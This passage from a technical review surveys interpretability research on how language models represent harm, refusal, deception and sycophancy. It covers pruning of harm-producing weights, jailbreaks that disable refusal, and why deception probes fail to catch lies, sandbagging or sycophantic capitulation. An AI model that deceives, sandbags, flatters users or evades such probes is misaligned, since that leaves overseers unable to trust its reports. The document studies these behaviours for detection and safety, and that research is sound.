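Another table in the paper appears to report the same last-token test but gives lower values for Llama and Gemma, which would lower that mean to 0.71. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the harm signal is concentrated along one direction under each reading, and more so under the first.

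The results of the two removal tests are compatible because they removed different vectors. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If w is their difference scaled to length one, then removing w from every activation gives

μ₊′ − μ₋′ = 0

The two groups now have the same average along every direction. A linear detector can no longer separate them by their averages, and if the scores in each group are spread symmetrically around the average, its AUC on those examples is exactly 0.5. This is true however many directions could detect harm beforehand. Suppose every harmful request shifts the activation by a + b, where a and b are perpendicular. Either a or b could detect harm alone, but the difference in means is a + b, so removing that direction removes the shift along both. A fall to nearly 0.5 therefore does not show that the model had only one direction for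 harm.

Shah and colleagues instead removed the probe's weight vector, which usually points in a different direction from the difference in means. If the cosine between the two is 0.5, removing the weight vector leaves 87% of the length of the difference in means, which a new probe can use. Their new probes could therefore succeed even in a model where Llorente-Saguer's test would fail.

The higher AUC at the last token has several possible explanations. Equal averages do not guarantee an AUC of 0.5 when the scores are skewed. The evaluation also included prompts from collections not used in the fitting, and the average difference between those harmful and harmless prompts may point in another direction. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities from a second mechanism for recognising harm.

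Comparing the two readings gives better evidence for more than one direction. On prompts in chat format, their directions were about 73 degrees apart at the same layer (a cosine of about 0.3). Removing the last-token direction lowered the AUC of detection at the last token by 0.19 to 0.40, but hardly affected detection from the largest values. The last-token direction comes from the same procedure as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, so it may reflect the coming refusal, while the other reading may reflect the harmful content of the request. In versions of the models from which other people had removed the refusal direction, the AUC of detection from the largest values stayed within 0.007 of the original. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues, who separate harmfulness from refusal.

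A weakness of the first reading is that it takes each coordinate from whichever token has the largest value, so the resulting vector may not match any activation the model had. Llorente-Saguer acknowledges that these tests find directions that can detect harm, and that only causal experiments could show which of them the model uses. To test this, one could steer with the direction from each token separately, and with Shah and colleagues' second set of probes, and see which of them change the model's answer to Zhao and colleagues' question about harm.

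## The weights that produce harmful answers

Steering and directional ablation act on activations, which change with every prompt, while the weights that produce those activations stay fixed once training ends. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked which individual weights a model needs to write harmful answers, and whether different kinds of harm need the same ones. They have since revised the paper and retitled it *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, dropping the word "unified".

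### Choosing the weights

The method is pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero. Let L be the model's loss on a harmful answer. The importance score of a weight w is

I = w × ∂L/∂w

Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by roughly −I, where the score I is w times the gradient of the loss with respect to w. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.1. The weights with the most negative scores, averaged over many harmful answers, therefore contribute most to making such answers probable. Weights with large positive scores make harmful answers less probable, so removing them makes the model more harmful.

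Some weights help with harmful answers only because they help with all text. To protect these, the researchers also scored every weight on ordinary instructions and answers. Here they ignored the sign, since any large effect on ordinary tasks is a reason to keep a weight. They then pruned the set difference

S = S_harm − S_ordinary

which contains the top weights for harm, except those that are also among the top weights for ordinary tasks. The protected list was 10 to 18 times as long as the list of candidates. What remained was about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

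### How much harm pruning removes

The main experiments used the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. Because these models refuse most harmful requests, the researchers tested them under jailbreaks, the strongest of which also disabled refusal inside the model. An automatic scorer rated each answer from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to answers that complied and supplied specific, relevant detail. Under the strongest attack, pruning could cut the average score by 92–97% while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by at most ten percentage points.

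Those requests came from the same collection as the pruning data. On 150 other requests, with the same attack, pruning lowered Llama's score only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned 32B model still scored 0.46.

Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size had essentially no effect, so the choice of weights matters. Pruning the next weights in the ranking instead of the top ones also reduced harmfulness, but by less, which means the set has no sharp boundary. When the researchers tried to remove factual knowledge with the same method, harmful writing declined along with trivia accuracy, so the method cannot isolate every ability.

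### Transfer between kinds of harm

To test whether different kinds of harm share a mechanism, Orgad and colleagues pruned weights chosen using examples of one kind and tested the model on another, after removing examples that belonged to both. Pruning the weights chosen from malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Pruning for any one category reduced harmful answers in all the others. It also worked in nine languages other than English, where it cut harmful answers by more than 99% under one combined attack.

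The sets of weights for different kinds of harm also overlap. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The index was consistently higher between two kinds of harm than between a kind of harm and trivia questions, where it was nearly zero. The protection step helps keep the overlap with trivia low by removing general-purpose weights. But it also helps keep the overlap between kinds of harm low, so it cannot explain why that overlap is higher.

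The form of the answers might explain some of it. Answers about malware and physical harm may both be long sets of instructions, which have little in common with a short answer to a trivia question. The weights for ordinary instructions should account for part of this similarity, but a closer control would compare harmful instructions with harmless ones of the same length and layout.

Harm directions can share a common part and still have parts specific to each category. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) examined the category-specific components that are perpendicular to the general harm direction. Steering with these components still affected refusal and the model's judgements of harmfulness. It also tended to increase alignment with the general harm direction in later layers, so signals that start out separate can converge on a common one.

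### What alignment training changes

The researchers could follow separability through training in the open model OLMo-3-7B because its developers released checkpoints from several stages. Using an attack that bypassed refusal without disabling it, they measured the largest reduction in harmfulness that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than ten points. The reduction was 47% for the base model, 78% by the end of pretraining, 82% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and 98% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones.

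Pruning often made refusal more common, so some of this growth reflects stronger refusal instead of a reduced ability to write harmful text. The results with refusal disabled are a better test of that ability, but they depend heavily on how much accuracy loss is allowed. The first two columns below come from the paper's first version, which set that limit relative to each model's own accuracy, and the last column comes from the revision, which set it in percentage points.

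| Training stage | Harm reduction, up to 10% of accuracy lost | Up to 20% lost | Up to 5 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.2% | 40.2% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 36.6% | 94.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 29.3% | 95.6% | 72.8% |

OLMo answers about 44% of the trivia questions correctly, so the five-point limit is about 11% of its accuracy. The three stages look alike just below that limit, but DPO appears to have changed the model substantially just above it. Separability probably grows with preference training, but the size of the jump is uncertain, and one sequence of checkpoints is not enough evidence that DPO caused it.

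Results from other models support a role for alignment training, with exceptions. Pruning reduced harmfulness by 92% in the chat version of Llama and by 48% in its base version, with a loss in performance of up to five points. In Qwen 14B, however, it reduced harmfulness by almost as much in the base version (94%) as in the chat version (96%). Orgad and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data already contained examples of refusal. Model size also matters. Among Qwen chat models, they could not separate harmful writing from other abilities at 1.5 billion parameters, and at 7 billion they could do so only with a considerable loss in performance.

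### Producing harm and recognising it

If a model used one mechanism for every task involving harm, losing the ability to write harmful answers should also make it worse at recognising harmful requests. To test this, the researchers asked pruned models whether requests were harmful and, in a separate test, why a request was harmful.

| Measure | Llama 8B, before → after pruning | Qwen 14B, before → after pruning |
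|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

Both models could still recognise and explain harm after losing most of their ability to produce it, but Llama now mislabelled almost a third of harmless requests as harmful. These results also depend on supplying the models with the start of each answer. Without it, pruned Llama refused every request for an explanation, and pruned Qwen refused 91% of the questions about whether a request was harmful.

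Writing harmful answers, refusing harmful requests, explaining harm and detecting it depend on mostly different weights. The Jaccard index is below 0.033 for every pair, which means that two sets of equal size share less than 6.4% of their members. This overlap is small, although random sets of this size would share almost nothing. However, pruning the weights for refusal also impaired detection and explanation, and in Llama the researchers found no way to remove detection without damaging the model's general abilities.

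Still, the result agrees with the activation experiments in which a direction could detect harm without controlling what the model wrote.

### From shared weights to one mechanism

Orgad and colleagues claim that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers, not that they are sufficient. Many separate mechanisms could share one necessary part. Suppose a model uses largely different weights to write malware and hate speech, but both tasks also need a small set of weights that lets it continue a text on a subject it has learned to refuse. Pruning that set would stop both, whichever examples the researchers used to find it. Haseeb and Tahir raise a related concern about attention heads, citing Li and Subramani, who found that circuits for different tasks overlapped substantially.

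Responses to harmless financial questions provide some evidence for this alternative. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, but should answer most others. After pruning, Llama's refusal rate on harmless financial questions rose from 2% to 70%. Qwen 14B usually still answered, but began with an apology 73% of the time, which it never did before pruning. The pruned weights therefore affect responses on subjects related to those the models refuse, even when the questions are harmless.

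Many of the pruned models' answers to harmful requests were repeated letters or loops of the same phrase rather than safe alternatives. Their answers to trivia questions remained coherent, so the damage is specific to certain subjects. But if a model can't write coherently about a subject such as poison, pruning has removed more than its disposition to help people cause harm.

The location of the weights also complicates the idea of one mechanism. For refusal, pruning the relevant weights in only five to seven consecutive layers worked as well as pruning them throughout the model. For harmful writing, the researchers found no such range. In Qwen 14B, the harmfulness score was 0.70 after pruning the selected weights in only the first half of the layers, 0.63 after pruning them in only the second half, and 0.13 after pruning them in both.

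The selected weights in each half can apparently make up for the loss of those in the other, so harmful writing does not seem to be a single chain of steps that needs both. The model may have several ways to produce a harmful answer, or the weights may make many small contributions to one total, with either half supplying enough.

Pruning leaves at least one way to get harmful answers from Llama. Under an attack that uses a very long prompt, the pruned Qwen models' scores stayed below 0.05, but pruned Llama's rose to about 0.25. At one intermediate prompt length, pruned Llama scored no lower than unpruned Llama, though at the greatest length it scored 0.24, compared with 0.43 for the unpruned model.

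Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples also restored much of the harmful behaviour. The automatic scorer often rated their new answers only modestly below those of unpruned models with the same fine-tuning. The gap was larger when a second AI judge rated how useful the answers would be to a malicious user. The quick recovery suggests that most of the underlying knowledge survived pruning, but it does not show whether the models rebuilt the old mechanism or formed a new one.

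### Directions in the weights

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for safety in directions of weight space instead of individual weights, and did not find it separated from other abilities. They decomposed the weight changes from alignment training by SVD and kept the leading directions. They then fine-tuned models on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the new weight changes that lay along those directions. This reduced harmfulness, but it reduced maths accuracy at least as much.

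They also compared the leading subspaces of different weight changes. Harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with maths training than with alignment training. This is evidence against a distinct safety subspace, because alignment training and harmful fine-tuning should both act on such a subspace, in opposite ways.

The two groups' results are compatible. A direction in a weight matrix combines many weights, so a few scattered weights that are specific to harm might barely affect the leading directions. Orgad and colleagues also excluded weights that ordinary tasks need, while Ponkshe and colleagues did not. Harmful writing may therefore rely mostly on general-purpose weights, plus a small number specific to harm. Model size could also explain part of the difference, since Ponkshe and colleagues tested models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the range in which pruning isolated harmful writing poorly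 or with large side effects.

### Emergent misalignment needs other weights

Orgad and colleagues proposed that shared weights also explain emergent misalignment. If all harmful behaviour depends on the same few weights, training that changes those weights for one subject changes them for every subject. The abstract of the conference version, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*, includes this explanation.

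The results partly supported the prediction. When the researchers used examples of bad advice to choose which weights to prune before fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell substantially, in most cases even when the pruning and training examples covered different subjects. Pruning random weights did not have this effect. The pruned models learned to give the bad advice as well as unpruned models did, so pruning limited how far the behaviour spread.

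But when the researchers instead pruned the weights for answering harmful requests, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. This is strong evidence that no single mechanism produces all harmful output. Models seem to need largely different weights to comply with dangerous requests than to give harmful advice that nobody asked for. Betley and colleagues found the same division in behaviour. Their jailbroken models complied with harmful requests without becoming broadly misaligned.

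Pruning worked, but Nadaf's weight edits failed. Nadaf made those edits after fine-tuning, and the weight directions they removed overlapped with the misalignment direction no more than expected by chance. Orgad and colleagues pruned before fine-tuning and chose weights by their estimated effect on the answer.

Nadaf found other weight directions along which the fine-tunes' changes were concentrated. Preventing a new fine-tune from changing the weights along these directions made misaligned answers less probable, but their rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. This constraint also greatly weakened the model's ability to portray a bad character on request.

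## Deception and sycophancy

Readers can recognise most harmful answers from the text alone, but a lie may look just like an honest answer. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest answers written by language models, counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, where a model's beliefs are what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. By this definition, whether "I do not know the answer" is a lie depends on whether the model knows the answer.

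Researchers look for deception in a model's activations, mostly with linear probes, but the probes often fail on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. This may be because models represent several kinds of deception separately, or because the probes learned the topic, format or instructions of their training examples. In the second case, the failure is weak evidence about how models represent deception.

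### Truth in two dimensions

Much of this work builds on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team paired simple factual statements with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and trained a linear classifier to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. The probe detected models that hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging), with an AUC above 0.96, but it also flagged fiction, role-play and some completely honest answers.

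A year earlier, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had shown in *Truth is Universal* that a probe for truth can fail when a sentence contains the word "not". One of them explains in a comment on the post *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs* that true and false statements separate along a different direction when they are negated. They therefore used a two-dimensional subspace instead of a single direction.

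A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose true and false affirmative statements differ by a + b, while true and false negated statements differ by a − b, where a and b are perpendicular. A probe trained on affirmative statements finds a + b. On negated statements, the gap between its scores for true and false is

(a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

This is zero if a and b are equally long and negative if b is longer, in which case the probe ranks false statements above true ones. A probe along a would still work on both kinds of statement. A probe can therefore score at or below chance on new data even though the model has a direction that works across all the data.

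### More complex probes

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested whether richer probes detect deception better than linear ones, as they should if linear probes are too simple for the task. They trained probes on activations from Mistral Small 3.1 24B at two depths, using examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and tested them on four of the seven datasets in Liars' Bench.

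Ordinary logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.47 across the four datasets and both depths. A classifier that also used products of pairs of activations scored 0.42, and one restricted to a two-dimensional truth subspace scored 0.48. The activations did contain information about deception, because new probes trained on half of each dataset averaged 0.93 on the other half. Those probes read the activations after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?" SAE latents did not help either. In Gemma 2 27B, logistic regression averaged 0.50 on the raw activations and 0.48 on 131,072 latents.

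The type of lie in the training data affected the results, but no type was consistently best, and a mixture of all three was never best. This doesn't show that the model represents the three types separately, since sets of fabrications and omissions can also differ in subject and phrasing. Moustafa and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance.

In one of their datasets, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. Logistic regression scored 0.14 and 0.13 on this dataset at the two depths, far below chance. They conclude that the model represents such a denial in the opposite way to a direct fabrication, but acknowledge that differences between the training and test data probably contribute to the low scores.

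Figures in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) suggest a simpler explanation, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, where the benchmark's own probe had scored 0.12 on this dataset. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 deny knowledge, but only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers do. A detector that only checks whether the answer is a denial therefore has an AUC of

½ + ½(125/139 − 135/2000) = 0.916

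A probe that scored every denial as honest would have the mirror-image AUC, 0.084. A score of 0.12 could therefore come from a probe that associates "I do not know" with honesty, without any inverted representation of deception. The inversion also depends on the layer. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes by much the same method at two layers of Llama, and the probes scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40.

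### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues looked for separate kinds of deception by writing pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts for 16 types from a 1991 taxonomy, such as bluff, evasion, forgery and white lie. For each pair, they fed Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements under both prompts and trained a probe to distinguish the two. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe saw "The blue whale is the" but not the word that made the statement true or false. The probe can't use a statement's subject to distinguish the prompts, because the statements are the same under both, but it can use the wording of the instruction.

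Across ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers, the probe using the generic prompt from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate data, had a mean of 0.721. Choosing the best taxonomy probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, was on a dataset that pressures the model to lie about facts it can otherwise state correctly.

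Picking the best of many probes using the test data exaggerates the gain. To check how much of the gain was luck, the researchers chose the best probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so most datasets favour particular probes. But a probe could suit a dataset because of the dataset's setting rather than the kind of deception it contains.

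They also generated a test set for each type, with instructions worded differently from those in training. The matching probe ranked among the top three for its own type in 8 of the 16 sets, compared with 3 expected by chance. Exact wording therefore can't explain the result, but the meaning of the instructions still could, because the training and test prompts asked for the same behaviour. For example, a probe for evasion may detect the request to be evasive rather than the evasion itself.

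In an analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of the lie. However, only the prompt distinguishes the two classes in training, and the prompts they wrote differ in phrasing as well as type.

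The scores from the 16 probes fell into four groups, so the probes do not correspond to 16 separate representations. One group contained only the probe for counterfeiting. In the tightest group, which included evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, the scores had an average correlation of 0.85. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent.

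In one example, the model was told to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked about a known software fault. It answered truthfully. The generic probe flagged the answer, but the probe for overt lies did not. This suggests that the generic probe may detect departures from the role set up by the prompt.

### Failed transfer and separate representations

A detector can score well without having learned anything about deception. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained detectors on text embeddings to catch sandbagging. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model, because the detectors had learned to tell the models apart. A probe trained on activations instead of text can make the same kind of mistake.

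In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to remove such irrelevant cues. A probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations during deceptive role-play scored 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then broke the role-play activations into their 100 main axes of variation (principal components) and looked for a small subset that would help the probe transfer better. A probe trained the same way on about 15 components scored 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained directly on those datasets.

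The original probe therefore failed even though the role-play data contained a direction that would have worked. But the search for that direction used labelled examples from the target datasets. About half of the components would have the right sign for a new dataset by chance, and the search could use the labels to build a good detector from those components alone, whether or not they represented deception.

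A second method avoids this problem. Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, and asked it to rate how well the contrast between them would generalise. The 19 components it rated highest gave an AUC of 0.881 on insider trading, recovering 78% of the gain from the search, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Surface cues thus explain much of the failure on insider trading, but the evidence that they explain the failure on sandbagging is weaker.

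In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statement, from logic to facts about fictional worlds, worked on the other four. They failed (AUC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to match the user's. The sycophancy dataset is unusually well controlled because the examples in each pair share the same question and description of the user, and differ only in the user's preferred answer and the model's reply.

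Training a single probe on all the domains together restored good performance on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists despite the failed transfer, though they suggest it may be a mixture of specific directions. A joint probe would also succeed if the model had only separate directions, because a single vector can detect two perpendicular shifts. So neither failed transfer nor successful joint training establishes how many representations the model has.

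Their comparison of models before and after chat training is more informative. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The datasets have the same format for both versions, so format can't easily explain the drop. Chat training appears to have made the models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood.

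They also removed several general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. These probes were accurate on their own domain and near chance on the others. Their directions could represent particular kinds of truth or quirks of each dataset. Steering Llama 8B with them raised the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one by about 5% on average, while steering with the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, but they suggest that steering with a direction that detects every kind of lie may not make the model more truthful.

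Cosine similarity can also be a misleading measure of how alike two probes are. Ying and colleagues found that it explained 56% of the variance in how well probes transferred, while a version weighted by the covariance of the test data explained 98%. The weighted version equals the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. Two probes can give nearly the same scores despite a low cosine similarity if they differ along directions in which the activations hardly vary.

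### Lies in the same words as honest answers

Al Zami and colleagues removed differences in wording from the test by using only the replies in the dataset of denied knowledge that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama 3.3 70B had given this reply as a lie 78 times and honestly 112 times.

One comparison used two kinds of direction, neither of which relies on hand-labelled lies. A persona direction, which is related to the persona vectors, is the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and when it plays honest ones, such as a whistleblower. A knowledge direction is the difference in average activations between 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The same prewritten denials follow every question, so the wording of the reply cannot affect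 the knowledge direction.

Random directions can reach an AUC well above 0.5 on so few examples, so the table gives the AUC that only 2.5% of 1,000 random directions exceeded.

| Model | Random directions, 97.5th percentile | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.602 |
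| Gemma 3 27B | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

The persona directions lost most of their advantage when the wording was held constant. One built from roles that deny or admit knowledge had scored 0.919 on Llama's full dataset, but only because it flagged nearly every denial, whether true or false. The knowledge direction beat random directions clearly in Llama and Mistral and narrowly in Qwen. The Gemma test is weak evidence because it has only 34 lies and matches only the opening sentence of each reply.

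The knowledge direction can't be relying on wording to separate the lies from the honest denials, because the replies are identical. It may be relying on the topic of the question, though, because the lies and the denials answer different questions. An ordinary deception probe at the same layer of Llama scored 0.779 on these replies, about as well as the knowledge direction, so the two may detect the same thing.

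Persona and knowledge directions are good at detecting different kinds of lies. In Llama, a persona direction built from 25 roles scored 0.980 on insider trading, compared with 0.881 for the knowledge direction. Across five datasets, the persona direction averaged 0.899 and the knowledge direction 0.825. Adding the two scores improved detection of lies in identical words by 0.066 but left the five-dataset average about the same, at 0.906. This is reasonable evidence that none of these directions is best at detecting all lies, but Al Zami and colleagues point out that it doesn't show how the model produces a lie.

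Tests on models trained to lie gave conflicting results. One such model knows the user's gender and denies it. The knowledge direction detected these lies slightly better than random directions in the Llama version (0.861 against 0.824) but failed in the Mistral version (0.440). Such results are hard to interpret because, as Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?*, many models trained to lie do not hold the belief they are supposed to deny. Detectors with good average scores can also perform poorly in practice. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of six detectors caught half of the lies in any model.

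### Deception with and without instructions

Most of these probes were trained on models instructed to deceive, but a deployed model would deceive without instruction. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026), half of the scenarios contained instructions for Llama 3.1 70B to be honest or to deceive, and the other half contained only an incentive to deceive. A judge model labelled the answers in the second half as honest or deceptive. Both halves covered fabrication and omission.

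A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with 98% balanced accuracy. Its training data contained no instructions to deceive, so it could not have learned to detect their wording. Probes trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with 89% accuracy at best, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. A linear probe can therefore detect something common to both kinds of deception. The difference-in-means directions from the two settings had cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions.

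Probes that classified deception by type transferred much less evenly. Those trained on instructed examples identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Those trained on spontaneous examples identified all of the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions. Probes may thus learn features common to both settings from spontaneous deception but not from instructed deception. Luikham suggests that noisier labels in the spontaneous data may also have kept the probe from relying on features specific to that setting.

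Luikham also steered with directions taken from the last token of the prompt. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how deceptive a judge model found the answers.

| Prompt | Type | No steering | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed to be honest | fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Instructed to be honest | omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |
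| Given an incentive to deceive | fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Given an incentive to deceive | omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |

Adding either direction produced deception in the other setting. Subtracting the spontaneous direction also reduced instructed fabrication from 92.8 to 37.8, and subtracting the instructed direction reduced spontaneous omission from 49.7 to 17.4. A probe that had learned only a topic or a format would not have these effects, so the shared component is more than an artefact of detection.

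The two settings may still use different directions. At the last prompt token of layer 35, their directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. The comparison is not exact, because the steering vectors came from layers 19 to 32. But different vectors may lead to the same behaviour, as with the rank-1 adapter for emergent misalignment. Spontaneous deception was barely detectable at that token, with an accuracy of 53%, although it supplied the best steering vectors. These results come from one model and from scenarios that GPT-5 mini wrote.

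*Rift* (2026) makes a broader case for a common representation. A probe trained only on English lies perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, which rules out English wording as the cue. Probes also transferred between lies told in role-play and lies told in a bluffing game. But the model was told to mislead in both settings, so this transfer does not show that the probes would detect spontaneous deception. Controls for answer length gave mixed results.

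### Agreement, praise and truth

Sycophancy covers behaviours that differ both in a model's output and inside the model. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. In sycophantic agreement, a model that can give the right answer instead repeats a user's wrong one, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. If the user had said 6, repeating it would be genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user is right.

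Nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts varied the correctness of the claim and the presence of praise independently, so neither the topic nor the format of the question can explain a difference between praise and agreement. Each dataset gave a difference in means for each behaviour, and SVD then found the leading direction for that behaviour across datasets.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. The cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. The pattern was similar in GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and two Llama models.

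The researchers steered three of the models along each direction to test whether they could change each behaviour without changing the others. The table shows the effects in percentage points, averaged over layers. A layer counts as selective if the intended behaviour changed by at least 3 points and by at least three times as much as any other behaviour.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another | Selective layers |
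|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
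| Llama 3.1 8B | praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

Steering remained selective after the researchers removed the other two behaviours' directions. It was also selective, though less so, on harder questions about common misconceptions, where Qwen3-30B had agreed with the user's misinformation in half of its answers. Removing one behaviour's subspace made that behaviour undetectable in the later layers but left the others detectable. These results are good evidence that praise and agreement do not share one sycophancy direction.

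The split between sycophantic and genuine agreement has another possible explanation. Suppose the model represents only whether it agrees with the user, which shifts the activation by a or −a, and whether its answer is true, which shifts it by t or −t, with a and t perpendicular. If all four combinations are equally common, the difference in means for sycophantic agreement, which is agreement with a falsehood, is proportional to a − t. For genuine agreement it is proportional to a + t. The cosine between them is

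(|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

It starts near 1, before the model has computed what is true, and falls to 0.07 when t is 93% as long as a. This matches what Vennemeyer and colleagues found, and it doesn't require a representation specific to sycophancy.

The same assumption predicts the selective steering. Adding a − t pushes the model towards agreement and towards falsehood. These effects both favour repeating the user's claim when it is false, but oppose each other when it is true. The experiments therefore show that agreement involves at least two dimensions, but one could label the axes either "sycophantic and genuine agreement" or "agreement and truth".

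Another result suggests that sycophancy involves more than agreeing and saying something false. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studied Gemma 3 in conversations where the user challenges a correct answer. Steering with a truthfulness direction from earlier work made the model's answers more accurate before and after the challenge, but did little to stop it from changing its answer. Steering with a sycophancy direction made the model switch to wrong answers much less often and hardly affected accuracy. If sycophancy were only a matter of agreeing and saying something false, more truthfulness should have reduced the switching too.

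The form of the pressure also matters. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found attention heads whose removal substantially reduced sycophancy towards a user's stated opinion while leaving accuracy largely intact. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer. The experiment identifies the parts of the network that cause the behaviour, so a probe responding to surface cues can't explain the difference. But only the stated opinion tells the model which answer the user prefers, so the model may need different heads to reach the same decision to defer.

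### Reasons for agreeing

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide agreement more finely, by motive. They wrote system prompts that tell Gemma 2 9B to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and ran each on the same 948 situations. They then subtracted the model's activations under a neutral prompt from its activations under each of these prompts. From layer 14 onwards, a linear probe identified the motive perfectly, while a judge reading only the answers identified it just 58% of the time.

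Perfect separation is unsurprising because the three conditions have different system prompts, and the probe may be detecting those. The researchers therefore also used situations that create the pressure themselves, with no persona prompt. A probe trained on these identified the motive 96.7% of the time at layer 18. But the situations differ between motives, so the probe may have detected flattery or the threat of conflict in the user's message.

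Transfer between the two set-ups is a better test, because one of them has no persona instructions for a probe to rely on. Transfer accuracy was poor at first, but it rose to 81.7% at layer 22 after the researchers removed a constant offset that the persona prompts had introduced. The probe therefore can't be detecting only the wording of the prompts, but it could still be responding to themes that the prompts and the situations share, such as flattery or conflict.

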